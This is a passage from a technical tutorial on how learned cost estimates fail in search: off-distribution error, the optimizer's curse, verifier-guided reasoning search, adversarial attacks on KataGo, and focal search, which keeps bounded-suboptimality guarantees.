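One cause is the number of actions. Each search could explore at most 10,000 state-action pairs and run for at most an hour, but the largest problem in one family has more than 46 million possible first actions. The researchers' other explanation, which is more relevant to guarantees, is that the network's estimates for different states were no longer comparable on unfamiliar problems, although it still ranked the actions within a state fairly well.

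For example, suppose two actions in state X have true remaining costs of 40 and 41, and the network estimates them as 60 and 61. In state Y, the true costs are 45 and 46, and the network estimates them as 30 and 31. A greedy program makes the right choice in both states. But a search that has reached both states at the same path cost will explore Y first, although X is closer to the goal. Admissibility depends on the values themselves, so correct choices within each state don't show whether the estimates are admissible.

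A high success rate doesn't require good estimates of the least cost. In Spanner, picking up every tool along the way is wasteful but always works, and Aichmüller and colleagues suspect that this habit explains the 100% success rate. The average plan lengths in Spanner are also misleading, because each average covers only the problems that the method solved. Greedy plans averaged 216 steps and weighted A* plans 14, but weighted A* solved mainly small problems. A fair comparison would use the problems that both methods solved.

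Weighted A* solved all 1,000 test problems in a 10×10 version of Sokoban, the same size as in training, and explored 207 state-action pairs on average. It solved 32% of the competition's Sokoban problems, which have grids of up to 99×99. The two versions differ slightly in their rules, so size may not account for the whole drop.

These success rates don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but an earlier experiment gives some evidence. In *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on exact costs from small problems in four families and tested them on larger ones. In Ferry, where a boat carries cars between places, a plain squared-error network had a mean squared error of 118.59, and the search solved only about 1% of the test problems with it. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between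 rooms, the search solved none with this type of network.

The researchers then raised any output that fell below LM-cut, a hand-derived admissible heuristic, to the LM-cut value. In Ferry, this cut the mean squared error to 10.50. The change affects only outputs below a valid lower bound, so at least 91% of the network's large squared error came from estimates that were too low, which is the safe direction for a cost-to-go.

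Training the network to predict a correction to a hand-written estimate, the FF heuristic, worked much better. FF estimates the cost of a simplified problem where actions never undo anything. It is not admissible, but it grows with the size of the problem, so the network has to learn only the difference. In Ferry, the mean squared error fell to 2.98. Networks that predicted both a correction and their own uncertainty solved between 91% and 98% of the Ferry problems and all the Gripper problems. FF alone solved 82% of the Ferry problems and 96% of the Gripper problems.

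### A second key in BoulderDash

A problem can also differ from the training data without being larger. In BoulderDash, a player on a 14×14 grid collects diamonds to open an exit, and may need a key to enter a locked room. In *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025) trained networks on problems that required one key, then tested them on 100 problems where the player needed two keys to pass two consecutive doors before reaching the diamond.

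Weighted A* with a learned heuristic solved 73 of these 100 problems. Four searches guided by a policy, a network that gives each possible action a probability, each solved all 100. All five methods had solved 100 out of 100 ordinary one-key problems, so the usual test showed no difference in how many they could solve.

With one key, weighted A* explored about 1,194 states per problem, while the policy-guided searches explored between 53 and 65. With two keys, weighted A* explored about 9,713 states on the problems it solved, and the others explored between 71 and 131. Weighted A* was already exploring far more states before the change, so the same loss of accuracy could push it over its search limit sooner.

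Tuero and colleagues suggest that weighted A* may have failed because it relied entirely on a heuristic trained on a smaller range of costs. They did not compare the heuristic's estimates with true costs, so the experiment does not show whether they were too high or too low. Two of the policy-guided searches also used a learned heuristic and still solved every problem, which suggests that a good policy can make up for poor cost estimates.

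As in the planning experiments, choosing between actions in one state remained more reliable than comparing costs across states. But a policy does not provide a lower bound on the remaining cost. Policy-guided search has an upper bound on the number of states it explores, which depends on the quality of the policy, and this bound does not limit how far the solution's cost is from the minimum.

### Why the estimates fail

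Training constrains a network's output only near the costs and states it has seen. Beyond the largest training cost, the output may level off and become too low, or keep rising and become too high. Suppose the true cost of a delivery round is the square root of the number of stops, so it is 5 for 25 stops and 6 for 36. A network that extends the straight line between those two points would predict 11.8 for 100 stops, where the true cost is 10. If the true cost grew faster than the line, the same network would underestimate. The direction of the error therefore depends on both the problem and the network, so a test on one family of problems cannot establish the direction for another.

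Some test problems contain features absent from a network's training data. Aichmüller and colleagues trained their network on the easiest level of PushWorld, a puzzle about pushing objects, and tested it on the next level. Five of the 68 new problems used a type of relation between objects that was absent from training. The network has a separate component for each type of relation, so it had no trained component for this one. They excluded those five problems, and weighted A* solved 48 of the other 63, or 76%. Counting the five as failures would give 71%, which is the more useful figure for someone who cannot choose which problems arrive.

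A change in the rules may not appear in the input. A car travelling at 1 m/s needs half a metre to stop if it can brake at 1 m/s², but a full metre if ice halves its braking. At 0.8 metres from a wall, its safety value falls from +0.3 to −0.2. A network that receives only speed and distance will give the same output in both cases, so if that output was correct on the dry road, it is 0.5 too high on ice. The tester has to recompute the true values under the new rules, because a comparison with the old ones would not reveal this error.

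A network can also be wrong about a rare class of states without much effect on its training error. If its estimate is 10 moves too high on one training state in 10,000, this adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error (10²/10,000). DeepCubeA's training procedure allowed an error of up to 0.05 before moving on to new targets, so it could miss a mistake of this kind. More training data from the same source would leave the class just as rare.

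For this reason, a test should sample each important class separately and report a violation rate for each. The 3/N rule then applies within each class. For instance, if 300 tests on two-key problems from one source found no violations, the rule would put the violation rate for two-key problems from that source below about 1%. Even 10,000 tests on one-key problems would not bound that rate.

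## How search picks out an estimate's errors

Testing each class of states separately still doesn't show how often a search will act on a wrong estimate, because the search compares many estimates and acts on the best one. Suppose a car's planner considers 100 manoeuvres that all end in a crash, each with a true safety value of −0.125. Its learned critic is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. In a test on randomly chosen manoeuvres, only 0.6% of the estimates would be positive, wrongly marking a manoeuvre as safe. But if the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 estimates is positive 46% of the time, and the planner uses that estimate.

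### The optimizer's curse

When a search picks the option with the highest noisy estimate, part of that option's lead usually comes from a favourable error. Smith and Winkler introduced this effect in 2006 as the *optimizer's curse*, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). It occurs even if every estimate is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals the best option's true value. The chosen option's true value cannot be higher than the best option's. So the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, unless the noise never affects which option is chosen. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages.

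The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for n options with the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The largest error is below xσ only if all n errors are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. For n = 100, this probability reaches one half when Φ(x) = 0.9931, so the median of the largest error is 2.46σ. The mean is slightly higher, because very large errors occasionally occur. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use a close approximation to the mean, in units of σ:

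Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/n) + 0.577 × [ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(e·n)) − Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/n) ].

For n = 100 this gives 2.33 + 0.577 × (2.68 − 2.33) = 2.53, and for n = 10,000 it gives 3.86. The exact means are:

| Options compared | Average excess of the winner's estimate over its true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ |

The common approximation √(2 ln n) overestimates the excess, giving 3.0σ for 100 options and 4.3σ for 10,000, when the correct values are 2.51σ and 3.85σ. The excess grows slowly with the number of options but in direct proportion to the noise. With 10,000 options, halving σ halves the excess, while cutting the options to 100 reduces it by only about 35%. Errors that all the options share do not add to the excess, since they cannot change the order of the options.

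A* searches for the lowest cost, so it tends to act on estimates that are too low rather than too high, which only slows the search. But its loss is limited by the largest overestimate on an optimal path, which is also a maximum of noisy numbers. If the errors are independent, this maximum averages about 1.9σ on a path with 20 states and 2.5σ on a path with 100.

The option with the highest estimate can still be a good choice. Suppose the true values of 100 options are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ as the errors. The highest estimate is then, on average, about 3.5σ above the mean of all the options. About 1.8σ of that lead is error, and the rest is a real advantage. Choosing this option works well for someone who only wants a good one, but someone who has promised the estimated value will fall short by about 1.8σ on average.

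### When unfamiliar options have larger errors

Off-distribution error is a separate problem from the optimizer's curse. A network can give a wrong estimate for an unfamiliar state even when there is no other option to compare it with. The optimizer's curse comes from comparing options, so it affects the selected option even when all of them resemble the training data.

If the errors are independent, normal and equally large for all options, a higher estimate makes a high true value more likely. Choosing the highest estimate is then on average at least as good as choosing at random, and adding more options of the same kind does no harm. This changes when the worse options have larger errors. For example, 100 familiar options might have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while ten unfamiliar ones have a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. Only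 9% of the options are unfamiliar, but one of them has the highest estimate about 72% of the time. With ten times as many options of each kind, this rises above 99%, so widening the search makes a worse choice more likely.

One remedy is to subtract a multiple of each option's σ from its estimate before comparing options. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) describes this rule from earlier work, which also proved that taking the largest estimate is suboptimal when σ differs between options. In the example, subtracting 2σ would almost always leave a familiar option on top. The rule requires knowing each option's σ, which is difficult for states missing from the data.

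A guarantee about the chosen option requires a limit on the error in the estimate of every option the search could pick. Suppose no estimate is off by more than ε, and the search finds an option whose estimate is within δ of the highest. The chosen option is then at most 2ε + δ worse than the best one, because its estimate may be ε too high and the best option's ε too low. A better search can reduce δ but does not change ε. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) states the 2ε + δ bound and notes that an average error on validation cases cannot serve as ε.

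### Planning with a learned critic

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from rewards by trial and error. One of them, MR.Q, trains a policy network, which chooses actions, and critics, which estimate the total future reward. It also learns to predict the next state, but only as an aid to training. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) used these predictions for planning. The planner generates many three-step sequences of actions and scores each one by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state. It refines the best sequences over several rounds, carries out the first action of the result, and then plans again.

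This was tested on simulated robots, with each system trained ten times for a million steps. The Gym scores are scaled so that an older algorithm, TD3, scores 1.

| Benchmark | MR.Q without planning | MR.Q with planning | Planning with the minimum of ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
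| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MR.Q predicted the next state more accurately than TD-MPC2, a similar algorithm designed for planning, on 13 of 17 tasks. Yet planning made MR.Q worse on 16 of the tasks and made TD-MPC2 better on 12, so inaccurate next-state predictions do not explain the drop. The critics were less reliable. In nearly every task, their estimates with planning were well above the rewards the robots went on to collect. In a running task called HalfCheetah, MR.Q's next-state error was a third of TD-MPC2's, but its error in the total score used for planning was 3.5 times as large.

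Chang and colleagues attribute the overestimates to a mismatch in training. The planner collects the data, but each update uses the critics' estimate for the policy network's next action, which may be missing from that data. If that estimate is too high, the error enters the training target for the previous state and spreads from there. Choosing the sequence with the highest score then favors sequences whose values are overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The experiment does not show how much each effect contributed.

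To reduce this error, they train ten critics and use the lowest of the ten estimates, both in training and in planning. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54σ too low for a typical option. When a planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 options, the winner's score is about 0.3σ too low, compared with 2.5σ too high with a single critic. With 10,000 options, it is about 0.3σ too high, compared with 3.9σ.

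The experiments partly match this arithmetic. Using two critics instead of ten lowered the Gym score by 0.63, and using five lowered it by 0.37, while twenty were no better than ten. Keeping the minimum in training but averaging the ten critics during planning lowered it by 0.33. These comparisons isolate the effect of the minimum, which the table does not, because the version with ten critics also changed three other settings. On the Control Suite, the improved planner still scored slightly below MR.Q without planning.

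The minimum of the ten critics' estimates is not a valid lower bound, because critics trained on the same data can share an error. If all ten overestimate a state's value, so does the minimum.

### Verifiers that score partial solutions

A language model can solve a mathematics problem step by step while a second model, a verifier, scores the partial solutions. Beam search generates several next steps, keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores, and discards the rest. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling, where the model writes the same number of complete solutions independently. The paper measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct, using two language models with seven billion parameters each.

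One kind of verifier, a process reward model, scores whether the steps are correct. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, search with this verifier led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. The lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 the search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, a set of competition problems, search with a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer fell behind at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

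The deficit grew on unfamiliar problems. When the training data included all five difficulty levels of MATH, search with the second verifier at 32 solutions was 19.3 points behind on level-4 problems and 23.9 on level-5. When the researchers removed the tested level from the training data, the deficits rose to 25.8 and 32.8 points. The researchers traced 77% to 89% of the failed searches to a selection step that discarded every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. Choosing partial solutions partly at random improved selection by up to 12 points on the unfamiliar problems.

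Coverage favours repeated sampling because the sampled solutions are independent, while those that survive a beam search may share an early mistake. It also counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which of the 32 solutions is correct. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of a single final answer on 23 sets of problems and found a much smaller difference. Picking the best-scored of eight complete solutions gave 72.7% and beam search about 72%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

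Greedy best-first search, which continues whichever partial solution has the highest score at any depth, reached only 46% to 48%. It compares the scores of early and late steps, although early scores are less reliable. The correlation between a score and the answer's correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The search also stops at its first complete solution, so it cannot choose among several.

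Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects with two scorers, a process reward model and perplexity, which measures how confident the language model is in its own text.

| Language model | Perplexity: 1 candidate per step | Perplexity: 16 candidates | Process reward model: 1 candidate | Process reward model: 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
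| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The standard errors are up to 3.7 points, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the two scorers clearly differ. The researchers attribute the difference to the optimizer's curse. They calculate that if one correct candidate is better than its n − 1 incorrect competitors by Δ, search helps up to about n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²) candidates. For Δ = 2.33σ, this gives 16.

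The formula is cautious because its approximation, √(2 ln n), overstates the gain. The best of 15 incorrect candidates would gain about 1.7σ on average, not 2.33σ. A more serious problem is that the model assumes equally large, independent errors. Under that assumption, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is on average at least as good as taking a single sample. If the losses with perplexity are real, they suggest that some wrong steps get systematically high scores or have larger errors. In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that beam search guided by a language model's own probabilities favours steps that had too little supervision in training.

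Even rare selection errors add up over a long solution. If a search keeps one partial solution and has a 2% chance of discarding the last good one at each step, it fails 45% of the time over 30 steps. Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a bound of this form in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. Their remedy lowers the combined score of partial solutions that resemble each other, since one error may have raised all their scores. With 64 parallel solutions on 500 MATH problems, this increased accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2% for one language model and from 76.6% to 78.8% for another. Keeping more varied solutions makes it less likely that one error removes every good one, but does not bound the error of any score.

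### Go opponents trained to find errors

An opponent can also search for an estimate's errors deliberately. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, chooses moves with a tree search guided by a neural network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that beat it in more than 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary did not play Go well, but it led KataGo into serious blunders. The main attack used a ring-shaped group of stones whose danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

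KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then stopped winning. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the improved networks. One won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, although 64 are enough for it to play at a superhuman level.

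Tseng and colleagues also alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, trained against this final program, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary won 81% at 512 positions, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer did not stop the ring attacks either.

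These defences reliably stopped known attacks and made some new ones harder. None of them bounded the remaining errors, although a human beginner can learn to avoid the ring attack. Ordinary games are a poor test because they rarely contain the positions an adversary looks for. Extra search by KataGo also helps less when the network makes the same error in most of the positions searched.

### A search that left its data at little cost

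Searching outside the training data does not always cause large errors. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (*Searching Beyond the Data*, 2026) studied Heroes of the Storm, a video game in which two teams take turns choosing five heroes each from a pool of 90. They trained a network on 1.94 million recorded selections to predict which team would win, then used tree search to choose teams with high predictions. They called a team rare if it contained three heroes that people had played together fewer than 25 times in the training data. Of the searched teams, 63% were rare, compared with 5% of human teams.

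The network's predictions were compared with 260,539 later games to see whether they were worse for rare teams. The comparison used the part of each team's prediction that came from the combination of heroes rather than their individual strengths. Rare teams achieved 92% of this predicted advantage, measured in log-odds, and common teams 87%. Under six other definitions of rarity, the network also did not overestimate rare teams significantly more than common ones.

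The predictions did show an optimizer's curse. Among the 10% of human teams with the largest predicted advantage from their combination, the win rate was about 1.4 percentage points lower than predicted. The shortfall was the same for rare and common teams, although the standard error for rare teams was 0.95 points.

To measure how much these errors hurt the search, the researchers used the same games to build simulated worlds in which every team had a known true strength. Replacing the network's predictions with the true values raised the searched teams' win probability by 1.6 points on average. A support floor, a rule that blocks rare teams, lowered win probability by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most settings. Even a search that used the true values lost 3.0 points under this rule, because the rule excluded good teams as well as bad ones. Training the search with the floor in place reduced the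 loss from the floor from 2.6 points to 1.1.

The floor would have produced a net benefit only if every rare team were about 4.5 points worse than predicted. In the real games, the extra error on rare teams appears to be at most about 2 points. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among 20 networks did not help either. The search chose almost as many rare teams as before, and they were no stronger.

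This evidence is limited because people chose all the teams in the real games, and a searched team may be harder to predict than an equally rare human team. In the simulated worlds, the statistical model's 90% intervals contained the true value for 89% to 90% of human teams but for only 63% to 89% of searched ones. The search also reused the same few hero combinations. One combination of three heroes, seen 13 times in training, appeared in 22% of all searched teams, so much of the result depends on it.

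### What separates these cases

The drafting search went only slightly beyond its data. Most of its rare teams contained a combination that people had played at least ten times, and only one team in 17,200 had a combination that never appeared in training. The network also received statistics about pairs of heroes and team roles, which helped it judge new combinations of familiar parts. The Go adversaries found a pattern that KataGo's network had not learned to judge, and variations of it kept working after the network had trained on examples.

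Another difference is whether errors feed back into training. The drafting network learned from the results of real games, while MR.Q's critics learned partly from their own estimates. Segan and colleagues also tried a version of their network whose input statistics included the results of the games it was learning from. This version was overconfident on later games. Searching with it raised the teams' predicted strength but lowered their ratings from independent models. The game and the kind of search were the same, so the training flaw was enough to make the search exploit the network's errors.

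Errors also do more harm when the program cannot correct them later. A beam search never returns to a partial solution it has discarded, so one bad score can make it fail. In drafting, a slightly overrated team still plays and may win. The average loss of 1.6 points matters little to someone who wants a strong team, but an average shortfall of 1.4 points would break a guarantee that the highest-rated human teams win at least as often as predicted.

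These problems can be tested for by collecting the states that the search selects and comparing their estimates with their true values. The results should be grouped by how familiar each state is and how high its estimate is. If the error rises with unfamiliarity, more data or a penalty on unfamiliar states may help. If the highest estimates are too high even among familiar states, such a penalty won't fix the problem, and a correction must account for the search's selection of high estimates, as some conformal methods do. A wider search compares more options and may reach less familiar ones, so a correction measured with 100 candidates may be too small for 10,000.

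## Letting the learned estimate choose the order while a valid bound gives the proof

If a problem has a valid bound, even a weak one, a program can keep a guarantee without correcting the network. It uses the learned estimate only to choose which state to explore next, and the valid bound to decide when a solution is good enough to return. Errors in the estimate then slow the search, but the guarantee still holds. The usual guarantee, called bounded suboptimality, is that the solution's cost is at most w times the optimal cost, for a factor w ≥ 1 that the user chooses.

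### How focal search works

The standard method is focal search, which Pearl and Kim introduced in 1982. Araneda, Greco and Baier (2021), in *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search*, describe it as a search with two lists. The open list is the one A* uses, sorted by f with an admissible h. The lowest f on it is f_min. The focal list holds only those open states with f(s) ≤ w·f_min. The program then repeats these steps:

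1. Take the state with the best learned score from the focal list.
2. If it is the goal, return the path to it.
3. Otherwise explore it and put its neighbours on the open list, and also on the focal list if their f is within the limit.
4. Recompute f_min. If it has risen, add the open states that now fall within the limit to the focal list.

The learned score can be an estimate of the cost-to-go, a probability from a policy network, or anything else that puts states in order.

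In the two-route graph from earlier, the route through A costs 2 + 3 = 5 and the route through B costs 3 + 4 = 7. Suppose the valid bound gives h(S) = 4, h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 3, each 1 below the true cost. The network outputs 4 for B, which is correct, but 100 for A, where the true value is 3. Exploring S puts A on the open list at f = 4 and B at f = 6, so f_min is 4.

| w | Limit w·f_min | Explored after S | What happens next | Cost returned | Most the guarantee allows |
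|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.8 | A, since B is over the limit | G enters at 5 and f_min rises to 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 | B | G enters at 7, over the limit, so the search explores A and finds G at 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 | B | G enters at 7, within the limit | 7 | 10 |

With w = 2, the network's mistake makes the answer worse, but not by more than the user agreed to accept.

### Why the factor holds whatever the network outputs

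The proof reuses a fact from the proof for A*. Until the search returns a solution, the open list always contains a state s on a least-cost path with its correct cost, g(s) = g*(s). This is true for any order of exploration, provided the program reopens states. Since h is admissible,

f_min ≤ f(s) = g*(s) + h(s) ≤ g*(s) + h*(s) = C*.

The search takes the goal from the focal list, and h is zero there, so the cost C of the returned solution satisfies

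C = f(G) ≤ w·f_min ≤ w·C*.

The learned score does not appear in either line, so the factor would hold even if the network were wrong about every state or an opponent chose its outputs. Because of the optimizer's curse, the search still picks states whose scores are too good, but the guarantee does not depend on those scores.

A false dead end is harmless if the program uses the learned score only to rank states, not to delete them. Suppose the road from B to G has length 1,000 and the network gives A an infinite score. An A* search that drops A because of this score returns the route of length 1,003. Focal search with w = 2 also explores B first, but G then enters the open list with a route length of 1,003, far over the limit of 8 for the focal list. A is the only state left on the focal list, so the search explores it and returns the route of length 5.

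Reopening can take exponential time, as in A*. *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (Yakovlev, Andreychuk and Stern, 2020) tested focal search with reopening on grids with moving obstacles. The search's run time rose sharply for medium values of w, and it did best for large ones.

The same approach works outside path search. In branch and bound, the program can use a network to choose which group of candidates to split next, as long as it discards groups only on a valid bound. In control, a learned critic can rank manoeuvres while a valid lower bound on the safety value determines which ones the car may carry out. In the earlier example of 100 manoeuvres that all end in a crash, this bound would be negative for every manoeuvre, so the car would brake however high the critic's best score was.

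### Learned guidance on sliding tiles and the cube

Araneda and colleagues trained a policy network for the 15 puzzle on 1.5 million examples from shortest solutions. It picked an optimal move in 87.5% of test states. If its errors were independent, following it for 50 moves would give a shortest solution only about once in 800 attempts.

They use the policy in focal search by counting *discrepancies*, the moves on the path to a state that differ from the policy's first choice. States with the fewest discrepancies come first. They justify this order with a rough estimate of the probability that a path begins an optimal one. Each move that follows the policy multiplies this probability by 0.875, and each move that departs from it multiplies it by 0.125/3, or about 0.04, if the three other moves are equally likely to be right. One departure therefore lowers the probability as much as about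 24 moves that follow the policy, so the program can ignore the moves that follow it.

With w = 2, this search explored about a tenth as many states as weighted A*, which ranks states by g + w·h using the admissible heuristic alone. It was only about three times as fast, because running the network made exploring each state roughly ten times slower. In tests on smaller problems with artificial policies, focal search was worth using once the policy was right at least 80% of the time. Its advantage disappeared as w approached 1.

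In *Bounded-Suboptimal Search with Learned Heuristics*, Greco and Baier (2021) did the same with DeepCubeA's networks, using w = 1.5 and a 30-minute time limit. They tried ordering by the network's estimate and by discrepancies. A discrepancy is a move to any state other than the neighbour with the lowest estimate.

| Search | 15 puzzles solved | States explored, on average | 24 puzzles solved | States explored, on average |
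|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A*, no network | 100% | 22,100 | 68% | 1,519,344 |
| Focal search, lowest estimate first | 83% | 10,414 | 96% | 4,465 |
| Focal search, fewest discrepancies first | 100% | 1,478 | 100% | 137 |

(The paper's text gives 56% instead of 68% for weighted A* on the 24 puzzle.) The better ordering uses only the network's ranking of each state's neighbours, not its values. This fits the earlier planning results, where networks ranked the actions within a state fairly well but gave estimates that were not comparable between states. On the 15 puzzle, the discrepancy search and weighted A* took about the same time despite the difference in states explored. The discrepancy search's solutions averaged 55.5 moves, about 5% more than the average of 53 for the shortest solutions and far below the 50% excess that the guarantee allows.

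Greco, Toro and colleagues (2022) tackled the harder problem of the Rubik's Cube in *K-Focal Search for Slow Learned Heuristics*, using a pattern database as the valid bound, DeepCubeA's network for the order, and a generous w of 2.5. In 30 minutes per cube, weighted A* solved none of 100 cubes and ordinary focal search solved 9. They then changed focal search to explore many states from the focal list at once, so that a graphics processor could evaluate all the neighbours together. This version solved 89 cubes when exploring 480 states at a time.

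Most of that gain cannot have come from faster evaluation. When the graphics processor handled one state at a time, the search solved 11 cubes and spent only 15% of its run time on the network, so eliminating that time would have made little difference. Exploring 480 states at a time also forces the search to follow many routes instead of staying where the network's scores are lowest. The search solved more cubes this way while exploring a fifth as many states. The proof holds because every state still comes from the focal list.

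### Finding an answer early and proving it late

In the small example with w = 1.5, the search found the route of cost 7 right after exploring B. The best cost was 5, so this route was within the limit of 1.5 × 5 = 7.5. But the search had not yet proved that. Its lower bound, f_min, was still 4, which justified returning a route of cost at most 1.5 × 4 = 6, so it had to continue.

In general, the search can return a solution of cost C only once f_min reaches C/w. No solution costs less than C*, so the search can return nothing while f_min is below C*/w, as Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Focal Search*. Better guidance cannot shorten this delay. If the valid bound is weak, many states have a low f, and the program has to explore all of them before f_min can rise.

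The extreme case is h = 0, which is a valid bound on any problem without negative costs. Suppose w = 2 and a Rubik's Cube is 20 quarter turns from solved. Even if the network led straight to a shortest solution, f_min would have to reach 10 before the search could prove that the solution was within a factor of 2 of optimal. The search would have to explore all of the roughly 800 million arrangements within nine turns of the start. For w = 1.5, the number is about 6 trillion.

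Guidance can even delay the rise of f_min, which happens only when no open state is left at the current lowest f. A search that always follows its scores may leave one such state unexplored for a very long time. Vu Duc and colleagues therefore follow the guidance with probability p and otherwise explore the state with the lowest f. Both choices come from the focal list, so the factor-w bound still holds. They tested p = 0.7 with seven values of w from 1.05 to 2.

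| Problems | Solved by focal search | Solved by Probabilistic Focal Search |
|---|---|---|
| 15 puzzle, three cost rules | 44.3% | 83.6% |
| Shortest tour of 40 cities | 78.6% | 99.4% |
| Shortest tour of 50 cities | 58.3% | 96.4% |
| Pancake sorting (flipping the top of a stack) | 70.2% | 72.0% |

On one 15 puzzle with w = 1.25, the number of states explored fell from 444,774 to 43,972. Pancake sorting gained little because its valid bound is already strong. In one problem with 101 pancakes, f_min was 98 from the start, so the limit was 122.5, and the solution had a cost of 117. Ordinary focal search explored 147 states, and the probabilistic version explored the same 147 plus 30 more that it did not need. The probabilistic version was also slower on the 50-city tours with w = 2, where ordinary focal search already solved every problem. The guidance in these tests was hand-written, so the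 gains with a neural network could differ, although the reason for the delay would be the same.

When the exact optimum is quick to compute, a program can avoid the delay. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) plans routes for many robots that must not collide. For each robot, it first runs A* to find the length of the shortest path, then looks for a path with few collisions that is at most w times as long. The second search therefore has the highest possible limit from its first step. At moderate to high robot densities, the complete planner took 23.5% less time on average than one that runs a single focal search for each robot. Running two searches makes sense only because the robot needs something other than the shortest path, which the first search has already found.

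### Explicit estimation search and multi-heuristic A*

Explicit estimation search, from Thayer and Ruml's *Bounded Suboptimal Search*, has a rule for when to raise the bound. Besides the admissible h, it uses estimates of the remaining cost and the remaining number of steps, which need not be valid. Adding the cost estimate to g gives a realistic estimate of the total cost, which can be higher than f. Among the states whose realistic total is within w times the lowest such total, the search first considers the one with the fewest estimated steps left. If that state's realistic total is within w·f_min, the search explores it. Otherwise, it applies the same test to the state with the lowest realistic total. If that state is also over the limit, the search explores the state with the lowest f, which can raise f_min.

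For example, suppose w is 1.5, state Q has a realistic total of 12 with eight steps left, and state R has a realistic total of 17 with one step left. If f_min is 12, the limit is 18 and the program explores R. If f_min is 10, the limit is 15 and it explores Q. If f_min is 7, the limit is 10.5 and it works on the bound instead. The realistic total must equal the actual cost at the goal, so a program that uses a network for this estimate must set the network's output to zero there. A negative output would let through a solution whose cost is over the limit.

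This careful rule does not clearly beat a crude one. Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022), in *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*, compared many such methods on 1,652 planning problems and several kinds of puzzle and route-finding problem. The best method alternated among a guided list, a list sorted by realistic total and a list sorted by f, and it beat explicit estimation search on most benchmarks. A more elaborate method that estimated the effort needed to reach a solution did badly, largely because it neglected f_min.

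_Multi-Heuristic A*_ (Aine, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2014) combines any number of unreliable estimates with one consistent heuristic, h. An "anchor" search ranks states by g + w₁·h, and each other estimate has its own list. The program explores a state from one of those lists only if that list's lowest value is at most w₂ times the lowest value on the anchor's list. Otherwise it explores from the anchor's list. The anchor's lowest value never exceeds w₁·C*, so the solution costs at most w₁·w₂·C*. In the version where the lists share path costs, the program explores no state more than twice, which avoids the exponential reopening of focal search.

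On planning problems for a two-armed robot in a kitchen, this version solved 81% within a minute, compared with 31% for weighted A* and 27% for explicit estimation search. The extra estimates were hand-designed distances. The guarantee was very weak, though, because the allowed suboptimality factor was 50.

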